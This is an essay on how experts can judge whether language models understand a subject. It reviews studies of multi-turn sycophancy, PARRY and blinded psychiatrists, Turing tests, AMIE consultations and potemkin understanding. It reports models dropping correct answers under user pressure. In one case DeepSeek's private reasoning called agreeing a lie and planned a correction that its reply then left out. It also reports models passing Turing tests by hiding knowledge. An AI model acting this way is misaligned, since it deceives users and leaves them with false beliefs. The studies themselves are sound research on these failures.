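Early tests of longer conversations used scripts. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun et al., 2025) tested 17 models in five-turn conversations, recording the average turn at which a model first departed from the position it should have held and how often it changed sides. All these models are now old, but the contrast between tasks is still useful. GPT-4o lasted 4.67 turns on average when it was instructed to defend one side of a debate and the user kept disagreeing, but only 2.92 turns when the user's question contained a hidden false assumption, which the user then defended. An expert's mistake is more likely to take the second form, as an unstated false assumption in a question.

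Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, used a model instead of a script to play the user. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, adapted to each reply. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2, on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, from gun laws to vaccines. In the direct form, the simulated user asked for the model's opinion and pressed harder over five turns. In the indirect form, the user argued for one side without ever asking for an opinion. Each model talked with simulated users on both sides of every topic, and another model judged its final position.

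The typical model took whichever side the user took on 50% of topics in the direct form, where the user asked for its opinion, and on 79% in the indirect form, where the user argued for a position. The indirect form is much closer to how a specialist talks, because a hydrologist with a theory about the wells will explain the evidence for it rather than ask for the model's opinion five times.

Nogueira and colleagues had about 300 of the conversations scored at every turn to see how the replies changed. The share of replies that matched the user's side rose from 22% to 71% in the direct form, and from 41% to 78% in the indirect form. Some of this rise may be harmless. Models often decline to give an opinion at first. If a model then stated a fixed opinion on every topic, it would match the user half the time, because half the users argue each side. The direct rise from 22% to 50% could therefore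 come from models revealing views they already had, but the rise from 50% to 71% could not.

The simulated user's skill mattered too. When a model already leaned one way, Claude Opus 4.6 as the user persuaded it to change its view in 71% of conversations, and two weaker models did so in about 59%. Specialists usually argue about their subject better than others, so they may also be better at persuading a model to adopt their view. But models differ greatly in how often they mirror the user. In the indirect form, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on only 8% of topics and Llama 4 Maverick on 95%.

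*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the conversation to 25 turns. A simulated user held to a common misconception throughout and gave a new argument for it each time. The researchers counted a collapse only when the model asserted the false claim as a general truth in its own voice. A human checked 100 of the judging model's verdicts and agreed with 88.

| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
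|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

These figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model missed the misconception from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which might have biased the results in its favour.

The totals could only rise with length, because a conversation stays in the count once the model has collapsed. If GPT-5.6 Terra had a constant 25% chance of collapsing in every block of five turns, 76% of its conversations would have collapsed by turn 25, more than the 65% observed. The table therefore shows that longer conversations give the model more chances to collapse, which is enough to make short tests look too reassuring. It doesn't show that the model becomes more likely to collapse in later turns.

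The simulated user was also far more stubborn than most specialists, and always wrong. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tried to make the pressure more ordinary in *FIGS*. Their simulated users each wrote five messages about everyday matters such as work or family, and the researchers looked for unjustified agreement, praise or advice in the replies. Eight recent models failed in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test this. Of the failures, 94% came after the first reply. An even spread across the five replies would have put 80% there, so failures did build up, but less than the 94% suggests.

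### The effect of earlier conversation

A conversation can also change a model's answers when the user isn't pressuring the model. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American college students used a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending about 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice about other people's quarrels, with and without a student's chat history in the input, and measured how often the advice did not fault the person asking.

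Adding a short profile of the student, drawn from the history, increased this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, the full history increased it by 25%, but artificial conversations unrelated to the student also increased it by 15%. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with the students' histories or profiles. A history can therefore make a model more agreeable, depending on the model and the form the history takes.

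The students themselves rated a second set of replies, which explained political topics. These replies reflected a student's views more strongly only when the model could work out those views from the history. A specialist's views on their own subject are probably among the easiest to work out. Starting a new chat is a weaker precaution in products that carry notes between chats, because the notes may contain the same information.

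The model's manner may also matter. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to reply more warmly. The instructions for writing the warm replies, given in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), called for reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend, with every factual detail unchanged. The warmer models still made more errors than the originals, by 10 to 30 percentage points, especially when users expressed vulnerability. Announcing the results, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) reported that the warm models were also 40% more likely to endorse users' false beliefs.

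The experiment used extra training to make the models warmer, so it doesn't show that a friendly conversation makes a model less accurate. Tang and colleagues provide the closest evidence on conversation. The models they tested weakened their position after 44% of the messages that appealed to emotion, compared with 26% of messages overall. A hydrologist who mentions that a village depends on these wells may unintentionally apply a little of this pressure.

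Over many turns, a model can stop behaving as it usually does. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity when it acts as the usual helpful assistant with its activity when it plays other characters, and used the comparison to build a scale for tracking models through a conversation. Models moved away from the assistant end most when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature. In coding conversations, they mostly stayed near the assistant end.

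Technical talk about groundwater is probably fairly safe from this drift. Dawkins's two days with Claude were riskier, since he asked what it was like to be Claude. Drift also seems to be a different problem from deference. When Kumar and Chopra removed the assistant pattern from the three models in which they had separated the two kinds of deference, agreement with wrong sources and wrong users barely changed.

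### When a long conversation hides what a model knows

The effects described so far mostly make a model look better as a conversation gets longer, because its answers move closer to the expert's. A long conversation can also make a competent model look ignorant. In one of Tang and colleagues' conversations, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that they detect metal electromagnetically and kept to this answer for several more turns, but at turn 12 it agreed with the user. Its written reasoning for that turn, which a user might not see, described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply contained no correction.

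In the four models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they examined, depending on the model and type of question. A specialist who talked a model out of a correct answer and then marked it down for ignorance would often be wrong about the cause, although written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its reply. The specialist would still be right to count the collapse against the model, since staying consistent is part of understanding in the working sense.

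Models can also lose accuracy in conversation when nobody argues with them. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models could do from one complete instruction and had a simulated user reveal the same instruction piece by piece. Average performance fell by 39%. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, so it came mainly from spreading the information across turns. The models tended to guess at a full solution too early and keep building on that guess after later information had contradicted it.

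Those models date from early 2025 or before, and the loss may well be smaller now. But specialists do tend to describe problems this way, mentioning the pumping rate in one message and the depth of the well ten minutes later. If the model's final diagnosis is poor, a fair check is to put all the facts into one message in a new chat. A good answer there would mean that the model could solve the problem but had lost track of the facts during the conversation.

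Chance adds to the difficulty. Nogueira and colleagues ran 148 of their conversations twice with identical settings, and the two runs led to the same verdict only 79% of the time. Replacing the model that played the user lowered agreement to about 73%, so most of the variation came from chance differences in how the conversation went.

### Which replies still count as evidence

A model can be right to change its answer under questioning. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that a reply is sycophantic only if the user gave a cue, the model shifted towards it, and the shift made the reply's reasoning worse. By this definition, a model that changes its answer because the hydrologist has produced a new measurement is not sycophantic. Pulipaka and colleagues also checked for the opposite fault, failing to change an answer when the evidence calls for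 it, and found no cases in any of their eight models.

Their rule shows whether the model was right to change its answer, but a judge also needs to know whether the reasoning came from the model or the expert. Suppose the hydrologist describes a small coral island where a well has begun to turn salty. Before pumping started, the water table stood half a metre above sea level, so the fresh water reached about 20 metres below sea level. The bottom of the well is 12 metres below sea level. The hydrologist asks what went wrong.

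The model first replies that heavy pumping near the sea often draws in salt water. This is true, but it is almost no evidence of understanding, because it appears in any introductory text.

The hydrologist adds that the water table has fallen by only 20 centimetres, and that the well had eight metres of fresh water beneath it. The model replies that pumping is probably not the cause after all, and suggests a cracked casing. This reply is evidence against the model's understanding, because it doesn't account for the salt water rising about forty metres for every metre the water table falls.

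The hydrologist then asks whether the model has considered what a lower water table does to the salt water underneath, given that fresh water is lighter. The model replies that the salt water will rise by forty times 20 centimetres, or eight metres, which brings it to the bottom of the well. It recommends several shallow wells instead of one deep one. The hydrologist's question supplied the step the model had missed, and the model added a textbook ratio, a multiplication and some standard advice. Even so, this is the most impressive reply so far, and the one the hydrologist is likely to remember.

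The third reply should count for little, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 70% of models that understand groundwater would find the missing step without help, and 15% of those that don't. Missing it multiplies the odds that the model understands by 30 / 85, or about 0.35. Suppose also that, among models that miss the step, 95% of those that understand groundwater and 85% of the others recover after the hint. The recovery then multiplies the odds by only 1.12. If we ignore the first reply and start from even odds, the odds are now about 0.39 to 1, a probability of 28%. A hydrologist who forgot the hint and credited the model with finding the step unaided would instead multiply the odds by 70 / 15 and arrive at 82%.

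Finally, the hydrologist mistakenly remarks in passing that a 20-centimetre rise in sea level would presumably bring the salt water up another eight metres. If the island stands high enough, the water table will rise with the sea and stay at about the same height above it, so the salt water will rise by only about 20 centimetres. The model politely explains this. The hydrologist's cue pointed to the wrong answer, so the model can't have got the right one by following it.

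If 60% of models with understanding would object at this point, and 10% of those without, the objection multiplies the odds that the model understands by 6 and raises the probability to about 70%. The first figure is only 60% because a model can have the knowledge to reject a slip and still agree with it, as DeepSeek did about the traffic lights. For the same reason, agreement would have lowered the odds by less than the objection raised them.

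The hydrologist probably couldn't do this marking during the conversation, because people rarely notice when their own follow-up questions give hints. Someone else could do it afterwards by underlining each idea where it first appears in the transcript and noting who introduced it.

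## Blinded comparisons by expert judges

Someone who grades a transcript afterwards has another advantage over the person who held the conversation, because researchers can hide who or what wrote the replies. This is called blinding. In a typical blinded comparison, a judge sees replies from a machine and from a person, and says which is which or which is better.

Psychiatrists were the judges in some of the earliest blinded comparisons, in the early 1970s. The program they judged was far simpler than a language model, but the experiments are still unusually informative because the researchers also tested a version that ignored everything said to it.

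### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Kenneth Colby's program PARRY simulated a man with paranoia. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews...* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) explains how it worked. PARRY searched each sentence from the interviewer for familiar patterns and classed it as malevolent ("You belong in a hospital"), benevolent ("I would like to help you") or neutral. A malevolent sentence raised the program's numerical levels of fear or anger, and with them its level of mistrust, while other sentences lowered all three. PARRY then chose a prewritten reply to suit those levels and the topic. If it found no familiar pattern, it asked what the interviewer meant, continued with the topic or changed the subject.

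Eight experienced psychiatrists each interviewed the program PARRY and a real patient with paranoia by teletype, a typewriter that sends and receives messages. The researchers told the psychiatrists that typing would remove cues such as tone of voice. They did not mention until after the interviews that one of the two patients might be a program.

The psychiatrists commented aloud as they went, and Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) reproduces some of their comments. One of them asked "How do you mean?" and got the reply "Shouldn't I be?", which makes no sense. The psychiatrist remarked that the question hadn't worked very well. When PARRY answered another question with a question, the psychiatrist took this as the kind of evasiveness common in paranoia. The same psychiatrist noticed that a later reply didn't follow from the question, but thought the patient might have become too defensive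 to answer directly. The psychiatrist interpreted as symptoms the kind of evasions that would have exposed someone bluffing about hydrology.

Colby and Hilf then asked whether other experts could spot the program if they knew there was one. They sent pairs of transcripts, one from PARRY and one from a patient, to 100 psychiatrists chosen at random. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) identified the program. Psychiatrists might know too little about computers, so the researchers sent the same pairs to 100 computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48%) were right. The 48% figure is the computer scientists' score, though popular accounts often attribute it to the psychiatrists.

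Both results look like guessing, but 41 psychiatrists are too few to show that psychiatrists in general could only guess. The usual 95% interval is

0.51 ± 1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 / 41)

or roughly 36% to 66%. Suppose 30% of psychiatrists could always spot the program and the other 70% guessed. They would be right 65% of the time on average, which is still inside the interval. Pooling the psychiatrists with the computer scientists gives 53 correct answers out of 108 and an interval of about 40% to 58%. At most about one expert in six could then have been a reliable spotter.

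Even the pooled figure is too precise, because it treats the 108 answers as independent. All the judges read transcripts from the same small set of interviews, and only three patients supplied the human side, one of them six times. If that patient wrote like a program, many judges would have had the same difficulty. PARRY also had help from a member of the team, who watched the psychiatrists' messages and retyped any that contained spelling mistakes, since even a small one could disrupt the program.

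Colby and Hilf acknowledged a more basic weakness. They thought the ideal judges would be experts in both psychiatry and computer science who conducted the interviews themselves, and they said that PARRY "would not pass such a stringent test". The eight interviewers could ask anything, but they didn't know a program was involved and so had no reason to try to expose one. The readers, who did know, couldn't ask it anything.

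### The version that ignored the questions

Colby also built a version called RANDOM-PARRY, which picked its replies at random from the same stock. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the team sent the transcripts, paired with interviews of patients, to 200 more psychiatrists. Of the 69 who replied, 34 (49%) correctly identified the program. Colby concluded in *Validation* that if even a random model passes a test, the test is probably weak.

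RANDOM-PARRY certainly doesn't understand the questions, so it provides the comparison that the hydrologist lacked. Psychiatrists mistook PARRY for the patient 49% of the time and RANDOM-PARRY 51% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 49/51, or about 0.96. A psychiatrist's mistaking a program for the patient was therefore essentially no evidence that the program could follow a question, let alone understand one.

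Psychiatrists could tell the programs from the patients when Colby asked them to rate specific qualities of the replies. His team sent paired interviews to another 400 psychiatrists and asked them to rate qualities such as anger, delusions and "linguistic noncomprehension", meaning failure to understand the interviewer. They rated PARRY significantly higher than the patients for noncomprehension, disordered thinking and bizarreness. RANDOM-PARRY scored higher still on all three.

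Psychiatrists could see that PARRY understood less than a patient did, even though they couldn't tell which of the two was the program. A reply that misses the point might come from a computer or from someone who is very ill, so noticing one doesn't settle which is the computer. A study of understanding should ask judges about understanding directly.

### Picking out Daniel Dennett

In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) trained GPT-3 further on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten questions, on subjects such as free will and whether robots could have beliefs, and collected four answers to each from the model. They discarded answers that were too short, and two others, but never chose answers for their quality. They also matched the answers' lengths and made the punctuation uniform.

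Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick his answer from each set of five. Most of them had read more than a thousand pages of Dennett. They judged finished answers, without asking questions or looking anything up. They picked correctly 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing and the 80% or more that the researchers had predicted.

That figure is the same as the psychiatrists' score with PARRY, but it means something quite different. With two options, 51% is what guessing would produce. With five, it means that the experts chose Dennett about four times as often as any one of the model's answers, which drew about 12% of the choices each on average. If we assume that an expert either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed evenly among the five, the share they recognised, r, satisfies

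r + 0.2 × (1 − r) = 0.51

which gives r ≈ 0.39.

Expertise helped. Ordinary participants, most of whom had never taken a philosophy class, picked the real philosopher's answer only 24% of the time. Readers of a philosophy blog did almost as well as the experts, at 48%, but most of these readers had graduate degrees in philosophy and had read a fair amount of Dennett.

The experts may have recognized some of Dennett's answers by how he referred to other philosophers rather than by their philosophical content. They did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with scores of 80% and 76%. Dennett had called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model mostly used their surnames, and some participants said later that they had noticed. On the other eight questions, the experts averaged 44%.

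Asked whether we could build a robot with beliefs, Dennett replied that today's smart machines have none, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five experts picked this answer as his. Eleven mistakenly picked one of the model's answers, which said some existing robots probably do have beliefs. Dennett's answer seemed to conflict with some of his early work, and he later wished he had added a sentence to his answer. The experts were comparing each answer with their idea of Dennett, and a model trained on his collected works could produce an answer that fit that idea better than his own.

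Something similar could happen to the hydrologist, who has an idea of how a good hydrologist talks. A model trained on the literature can probably talk that way, and it may sound more like a hydrologist than a colleague with an unusual but correct view of the salty wells.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues did not think that GPT-3, now a very old model, had philosophical opinions or understood philosophy. They also stressed that their experiment wasn't a Turing test, and assumed that the experts would have reliably identified Dennett if they could have questioned both him and the model. An expert chose one of the model's answers even though it said that Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves*, which came out in 2003, would appear next year. A single follow-up question about the book might have revealed that the answer wasn't Dennett's.

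### Turing tests with more time

Judges in a Turing test can ask follow-up questions, and recent tests have given them more time to do so. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, repeated their five-minute experiment with a 15-minute limit and 205 new online participants. The judges took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time and Llama 3.1 56% of the time, when both models played the same slangy young person as in the earlier experiment. They took ELIZA for the human only 17% of the time, so they weren't answering carelessly.

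Neither the extra ten minutes nor greater self-reported knowledge of language models brought the interrogators above chance. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) also found no significant effect of length when people tried to tell AI-written group discussions from real ones. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a far larger game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model, and 68% of their guesses were right. The judges in all these tests were lay people, and Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology to see whether anyone can do reliably better.

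Better judges wouldn't make this test a good measure of understanding, because it rewards models for hiding their ability. When interrogators chose a witness as human for not knowing something, they were unusually accurate. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explained that the models won by making humanlike mistakes, not by displaying knowledge. A model that could explain the groundwater of any island in perfect detail would do badly in this test unless it hid that ability.

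In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a Turing test in Finnish. Their judges had long experience of the language and culture the model had to imitate, though they weren't specialists in a subject. Each judge sent questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, saw both answers side by side, and gave a reason for each guess. The model worked from a persona it had written itself, which included instructions to use everyday expressions and incomplete sentences.

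The researchers expected the Finns to spot the model. Of 36 judges, 17 were right in the end, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The games took between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked an average of only about five questions each, so the questioning was limited. The sample is also small, and among the 33 who decided, the confidence interval for the share who were right runs from about 34% to 69%.

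The judges' reasons are more informative than the total. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author in 23 guesses. Two of those were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. Judges did better when they looked at memories, tastes and experiences, but those who did so tended to be less confident in their final verdict.

In earlier games of this kind, where the impostors were people, language was consistently the best clue, because an outsider pretending to belong usually gets the group's idiom wrong. The Finnish judges also relied on language, and it misled them about a model.

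Many experts probably carry similar methods into a conversation with a model. A hydrologist who has examined students for twenty years may have learnt that anyone who uses the jargon correctly and casually has usually done the fieldwork. That rule may work for students because they find it hard to pick up the jargon without the fieldwork, but a model can do so easily. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test with rock climbers, in which a model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Experts can still find a weakness if they ask about the right things, but they may not know from their experience with people what to ask about.

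### Physicians who compared consultations

Medical researchers have asked specialists how good each consultation was, which is a more useful question. Google has tested its medical system AMIE this way. In typed consultations with actors, including those in a 2025 study by Tu and colleagues, such systems matched or outperformed primary care physicians. But physicians are more used to speaking with patients than typing to them, so those comparisons may have underestimated the physicians. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared AI with physicians over video calls.

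Fifteen actors played patients in 100 scripted cases. AMIE handled all the cases, and so did ten physicians as a group, in calls of about nine minutes. Twenty other physicians then reviewed the recordings, transcripts and written conclusions in random order, and scored each consultation on general scales and on a 20-point checklist written for that case. These judges were specialists in the subject, but they didn't talk with AMIE, and AMIE asked most of the questions in the conversations they judged.

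| | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis | 91% | 77% |
| Checklist points, overall | 83% | 68% |
| Checklist points, clinical reasoning | 90% | 76% |
| Checklist points, observation and examination | 74% | 47% |
| Empathy, as rated by the reviewing physicians | 82% | 71% |

Nagda and colleagues tried to hide which consultations were AMIE's. The physicians switched off their cameras, since AMIE had no face, and everyone used the same video interface. But AMIE's synthetic voice sounded different from a person's, and the researchers acknowledge that the blinding was incomplete. The reviewers could probably often tell which consultations were AMIE's.

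A reviewer's opinion of AI can do little to affect their judgment of whether a diagnosis matches the one in the script, but it can more easily affect their rating of empathy. The diagnostic result is therefore the most trustworthy in the table. But when AMIE and the physicians could each list three possible diagnoses, AMIE included the right one in 98% of cases and the physicians in 90%, a gap that could be due to chance.

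The largest gap, in observation and examination, is the hardest to interpret. AMIE regularly guided patients through movements on camera, while the physicians often relied on questions. Nagda and colleagues suggest that the physicians were following habits from the clinic, where they would examine the patient in person. Their lower score may reflect habit more than a poorer grasp of medicine. The study also comes from AMIE's developers, and its patients were actors.

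Judges outside a conversation avoid some influences, such as the wish to be agreed with, but they are not necessarily stricter than the people who took part. The physicians who reviewed AMIE's conversations rated it higher than the humans it was compared with at building a relationship. The actors leaned towards the humans on rapport, but the difference was not statistically significant. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) examined AMIE in a real clinic. On the criteria that both groups rated, the clinicians who evaluated its conversations tended to be more favourable than the patients who had taken part in them.

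### What a label adds

An unblinded judge's verdict depends on both the conversation and the judge's prior beliefs about its source. Those beliefs can have a strong effect, as they did on the psychiatrists who interviewed PARRY. The researchers hid that PARRY was a program and led the psychiatrists to believe that it was a hospital patient, so the psychiatrists attributed its nonsense to illness. If they had been told that it was a program, they would probably have seen the same replies as faults.

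Researchers can measure the effect of a label by showing the same text to different judges under different labels. Suppose 200 hydrologists read one transcript about the salty wells. Half of them believe a consultant wrote the answers, and 80 of those 100 say the author understands groundwater. The other half believe a language model wrote the answers, and 55 of them say the author understands groundwater. Since both groups read the same transcript, the 25-percentage-point gap comes from the label, apart from some chance variation.

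Labels can distort experts' verdicts even if the average gap is small. If half the hydrologists are sceptics who mark a model down by 20 points and half are enthusiasts who mark it up by 20, the average effect is zero, but every verdict is off by 20 points. Readers of a single unblinded verdict usually can't tell whether the expert was too harsh or too generous.

Labels can also change the conversation before anyone judges it. Nagda and colleagues cite a finding by Reis and colleagues that patients describe their symptoms less well when they believe they are talking to a chatbot instead of a physician. A poorer description may lead to a poorer diagnosis. A hydrologist who knows they are talking to a model might similarly leave out context, or explain more than a colleague would need. Hiding the source from a later reader doesn't undo this, because the effect is already in the transcript.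 Colby's team hid the source from the eight interviewers as well, to stop them from asking irrelevant questions.

### Why passing for an expert is not the same as understanding

If judges can't tell a model from an expert, the two are similar in whatever the judges looked at. How much that implies about understanding depends on the expert, the judges and the questions.

The human in the comparison may set a low standard. PARRY only had to resemble patients whose replies were often hard to follow. A model that matches a physician who is right 77% of the time could also share that physician's mistakes, and so could the reviewer. If a model and a human consultant both give the sea as the reason the wells are salty, and the blinded judge agrees, the judge will find both answers equally good even if the cause is old brine.

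Blinding also leaves the text unchanged, so difficult prose, a confident tone and the questioner's hints can still sway the judge. Armstrong's management professors, for example, didn't know whose research they were rating.

Being able to identify the model also doesn't show that it lacks understanding. A judge may identify it every time because it answers in four seconds, never misremembers a constant, or covers five possibilities where a colleague would mention two. Some of these traits count in favour of its understanding. Blinded judges should therefore say which answer is better and why, as the reviewing physicians did, as well as which one came from the model.

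The choice of questions matters most. Suppose a researcher prepares twenty questions about groundwater. Eighteen are standard questions with answers in textbooks, so a model without understanding answers them as well as a human hydrologist. The other two are unfamiliar cases that require understanding, and only the human answers them correctly. Each judge sees one question, chosen at random, with both answers, and must identify the model.

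Assume that the judges are perfect, in the sense that they catch every error. They will identify the model whenever they see one of the two unfamiliar cases, which is 10% of the time, and will have to guess on the other 90%. Their expected score is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

or 55%. With 41 judges, nobody could distinguish that from chance. The researcher might announce that experts can't tell the model from a hydrologist, although it failed every question that required understanding. If all twenty questions had been unfamiliar cases of this kind, the same judges would have identified the model every time.

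## Adversarial questioning

A friendly conversation produces few questions that a model without understanding would fail, so an expert has to write them deliberately. An adversarial question is designed to distinguish real competence from a plausible imitation. It can be simple, since one unusual detail can expose a memorised answer. Obscurity alone is not enough, because a model may recall an obscure constant without understanding anything. The expert should work out the right answer before asking, because fluent wording can make a wrong answer seem reasonable.

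### Four kinds of trap

The easiest trap to write is a question that rests on a mistake, as Hofstadter and Bender's nonsense questions to GPT-3 did. Suppose the hydrologist asks how best to measure the porosity of the water table on a coral island. Porosity is the share of a rock's volume that is empty space, and the water table is only the level below which the ground is saturated, so it has no porosity. A model that understands both terms can point this out, while one that has only seen them in the same textbooks may recommend a method. A model also passes if it assumes the hydrologist means the rock around the water table, says so, and answers for the rock.

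The hydrologist can also take a textbook case and change a fact that matters. The forty-to-one rule comes from the densities of the two kinds of water:

ratio = density of fresh water / (density of salt water − density of fresh water)

For seawater the ratio is 1 / (1.025 − 1), or 40. The hydrologist describes an island in a salt lake whose water is 10% denser than fresh water, with a water table half a metre above the lake. The ratio there is 1 / (1.1 − 1), or 10, so the fresh water reaches five metres below lake level. A model that uses the textbook ratio of 40 will give an answer of twenty metres.

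Asking a model to apply a definition it has just given tests whether it can use the definition as well as state it. Suppose it correctly defines a confined aquifer as a water-bearing layer under one that barely lets water through, with enough pressure to push water in a well above the top of the aquifer. A hydrologist then describes a well drilled through ten metres of clay into sand, where the water stands three metres below the top of the sand. The sand there is not confined by the model's definition, but the clay could mislead the model because it makes the sand look confined.

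An expert can reword a question to test whether a good answer depended on a familiar phrase. In one chat, the hydrologist asks how far the salt water under an ocean island will eventually rise if the water table falls by 30 centimetres and stays there. In a new chat, an islander says that the water in a shallow well has dropped by 30 centimetres for good, and asks how much closer the salt will come. The correct answer to both questions is about twelve metres.

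### Stating a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models can define a concept but not use it. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

Their argument starts with why exams work on people. An exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions, but people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule all of those out. Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S such that:

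if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, no person could get all of S right and still misunderstand the concept. If every student who can explain where the ratio of forty comes from can also solve the salt lake problem, the explanation is a keystone for students. A model that gives the same explanation but then wrongly answers twenty metres has what Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding. An exam written for people is sure to be valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people.

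"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias. The researchers marked 94.2% of the models' definitions correct. The models then had to decide whether given examples fitted the concept, produce examples that met set conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and psychologists labelled the ones about bias. These specialists helped to set the answers but didn't talk to the models.

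After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. When classifying examples, they got about 28% of the yes-or-no questions wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The published failure rate for classification is 55% because it is scaled so that guessing scores 100%. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

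The researchers also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether what they had produced fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while the reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time. An expert can use this check even without knowing the right answer, because one of two contradictory replies to a clear question must be wrong. Agreement between the replies proves much less, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

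A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't use, and that the experiment had no human baseline. The missing baseline is a serious gap, because the argument depends on how people behave. The post also halves all three failure rates to undo the scaling, but Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the classification rate.

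Some of the tasks also tested more than understanding of the concept. One required a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can gain without another losing. A person who understands Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong. Gemini 2.0 failed every production task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 failed none of those on psychological bias, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the task.

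These models are old, and later evidence suggests the gap has narrowed but not closed. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models recognise acceptable answers with how well they list them. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 and a version of Claude Opus judged answers correctly 93% to 96% of the time, but their scores for listing answers were 26 and 8 percentage points lower, respectively. Both models had reasoning switched off, so the gap may be smaller in normal use.

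In a related experiment for *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a qualifying phrase or swapping key terms. Most of the newer models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught the false definitions but also rejected many correct ones, sometimes inventing faults in them. Trap questions alone would not have revealed this second problem. The researchers had expected these models to recognise the correct definitions and miss the subtle errors. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed a problem with a false definition but accepted it anyway.

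An expert who asks only trick questions will be most impressed by a model that objects to everything. A trick question about the porosity of the water table needs to be paired with a sound one, such as how to measure the porosity of the limestone just below it. A model shows that it can tell the two apart only if it objects to the first and answers the second.

### Right once and right every time

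A model can also pass a trap by luck, or fail one it would usually pass. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture or following a simple rule. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers asked each of the 18 models every question six times, each time in a new conversation, and another model marked the answers.

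The usual score is the share of single answers that are right. The stricter score is the chance of getting all four variants right on four runs each, or sixteen correct answers. For a question that a model answered correctly c times out of six, the chance that four runs drawn at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. The family's score is the product of this figure for its four questions. The standard is severe. If a model slips once in six runs on one question, that question scores 5/15, and the family's score falls to a third even if every other answer is right.

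| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

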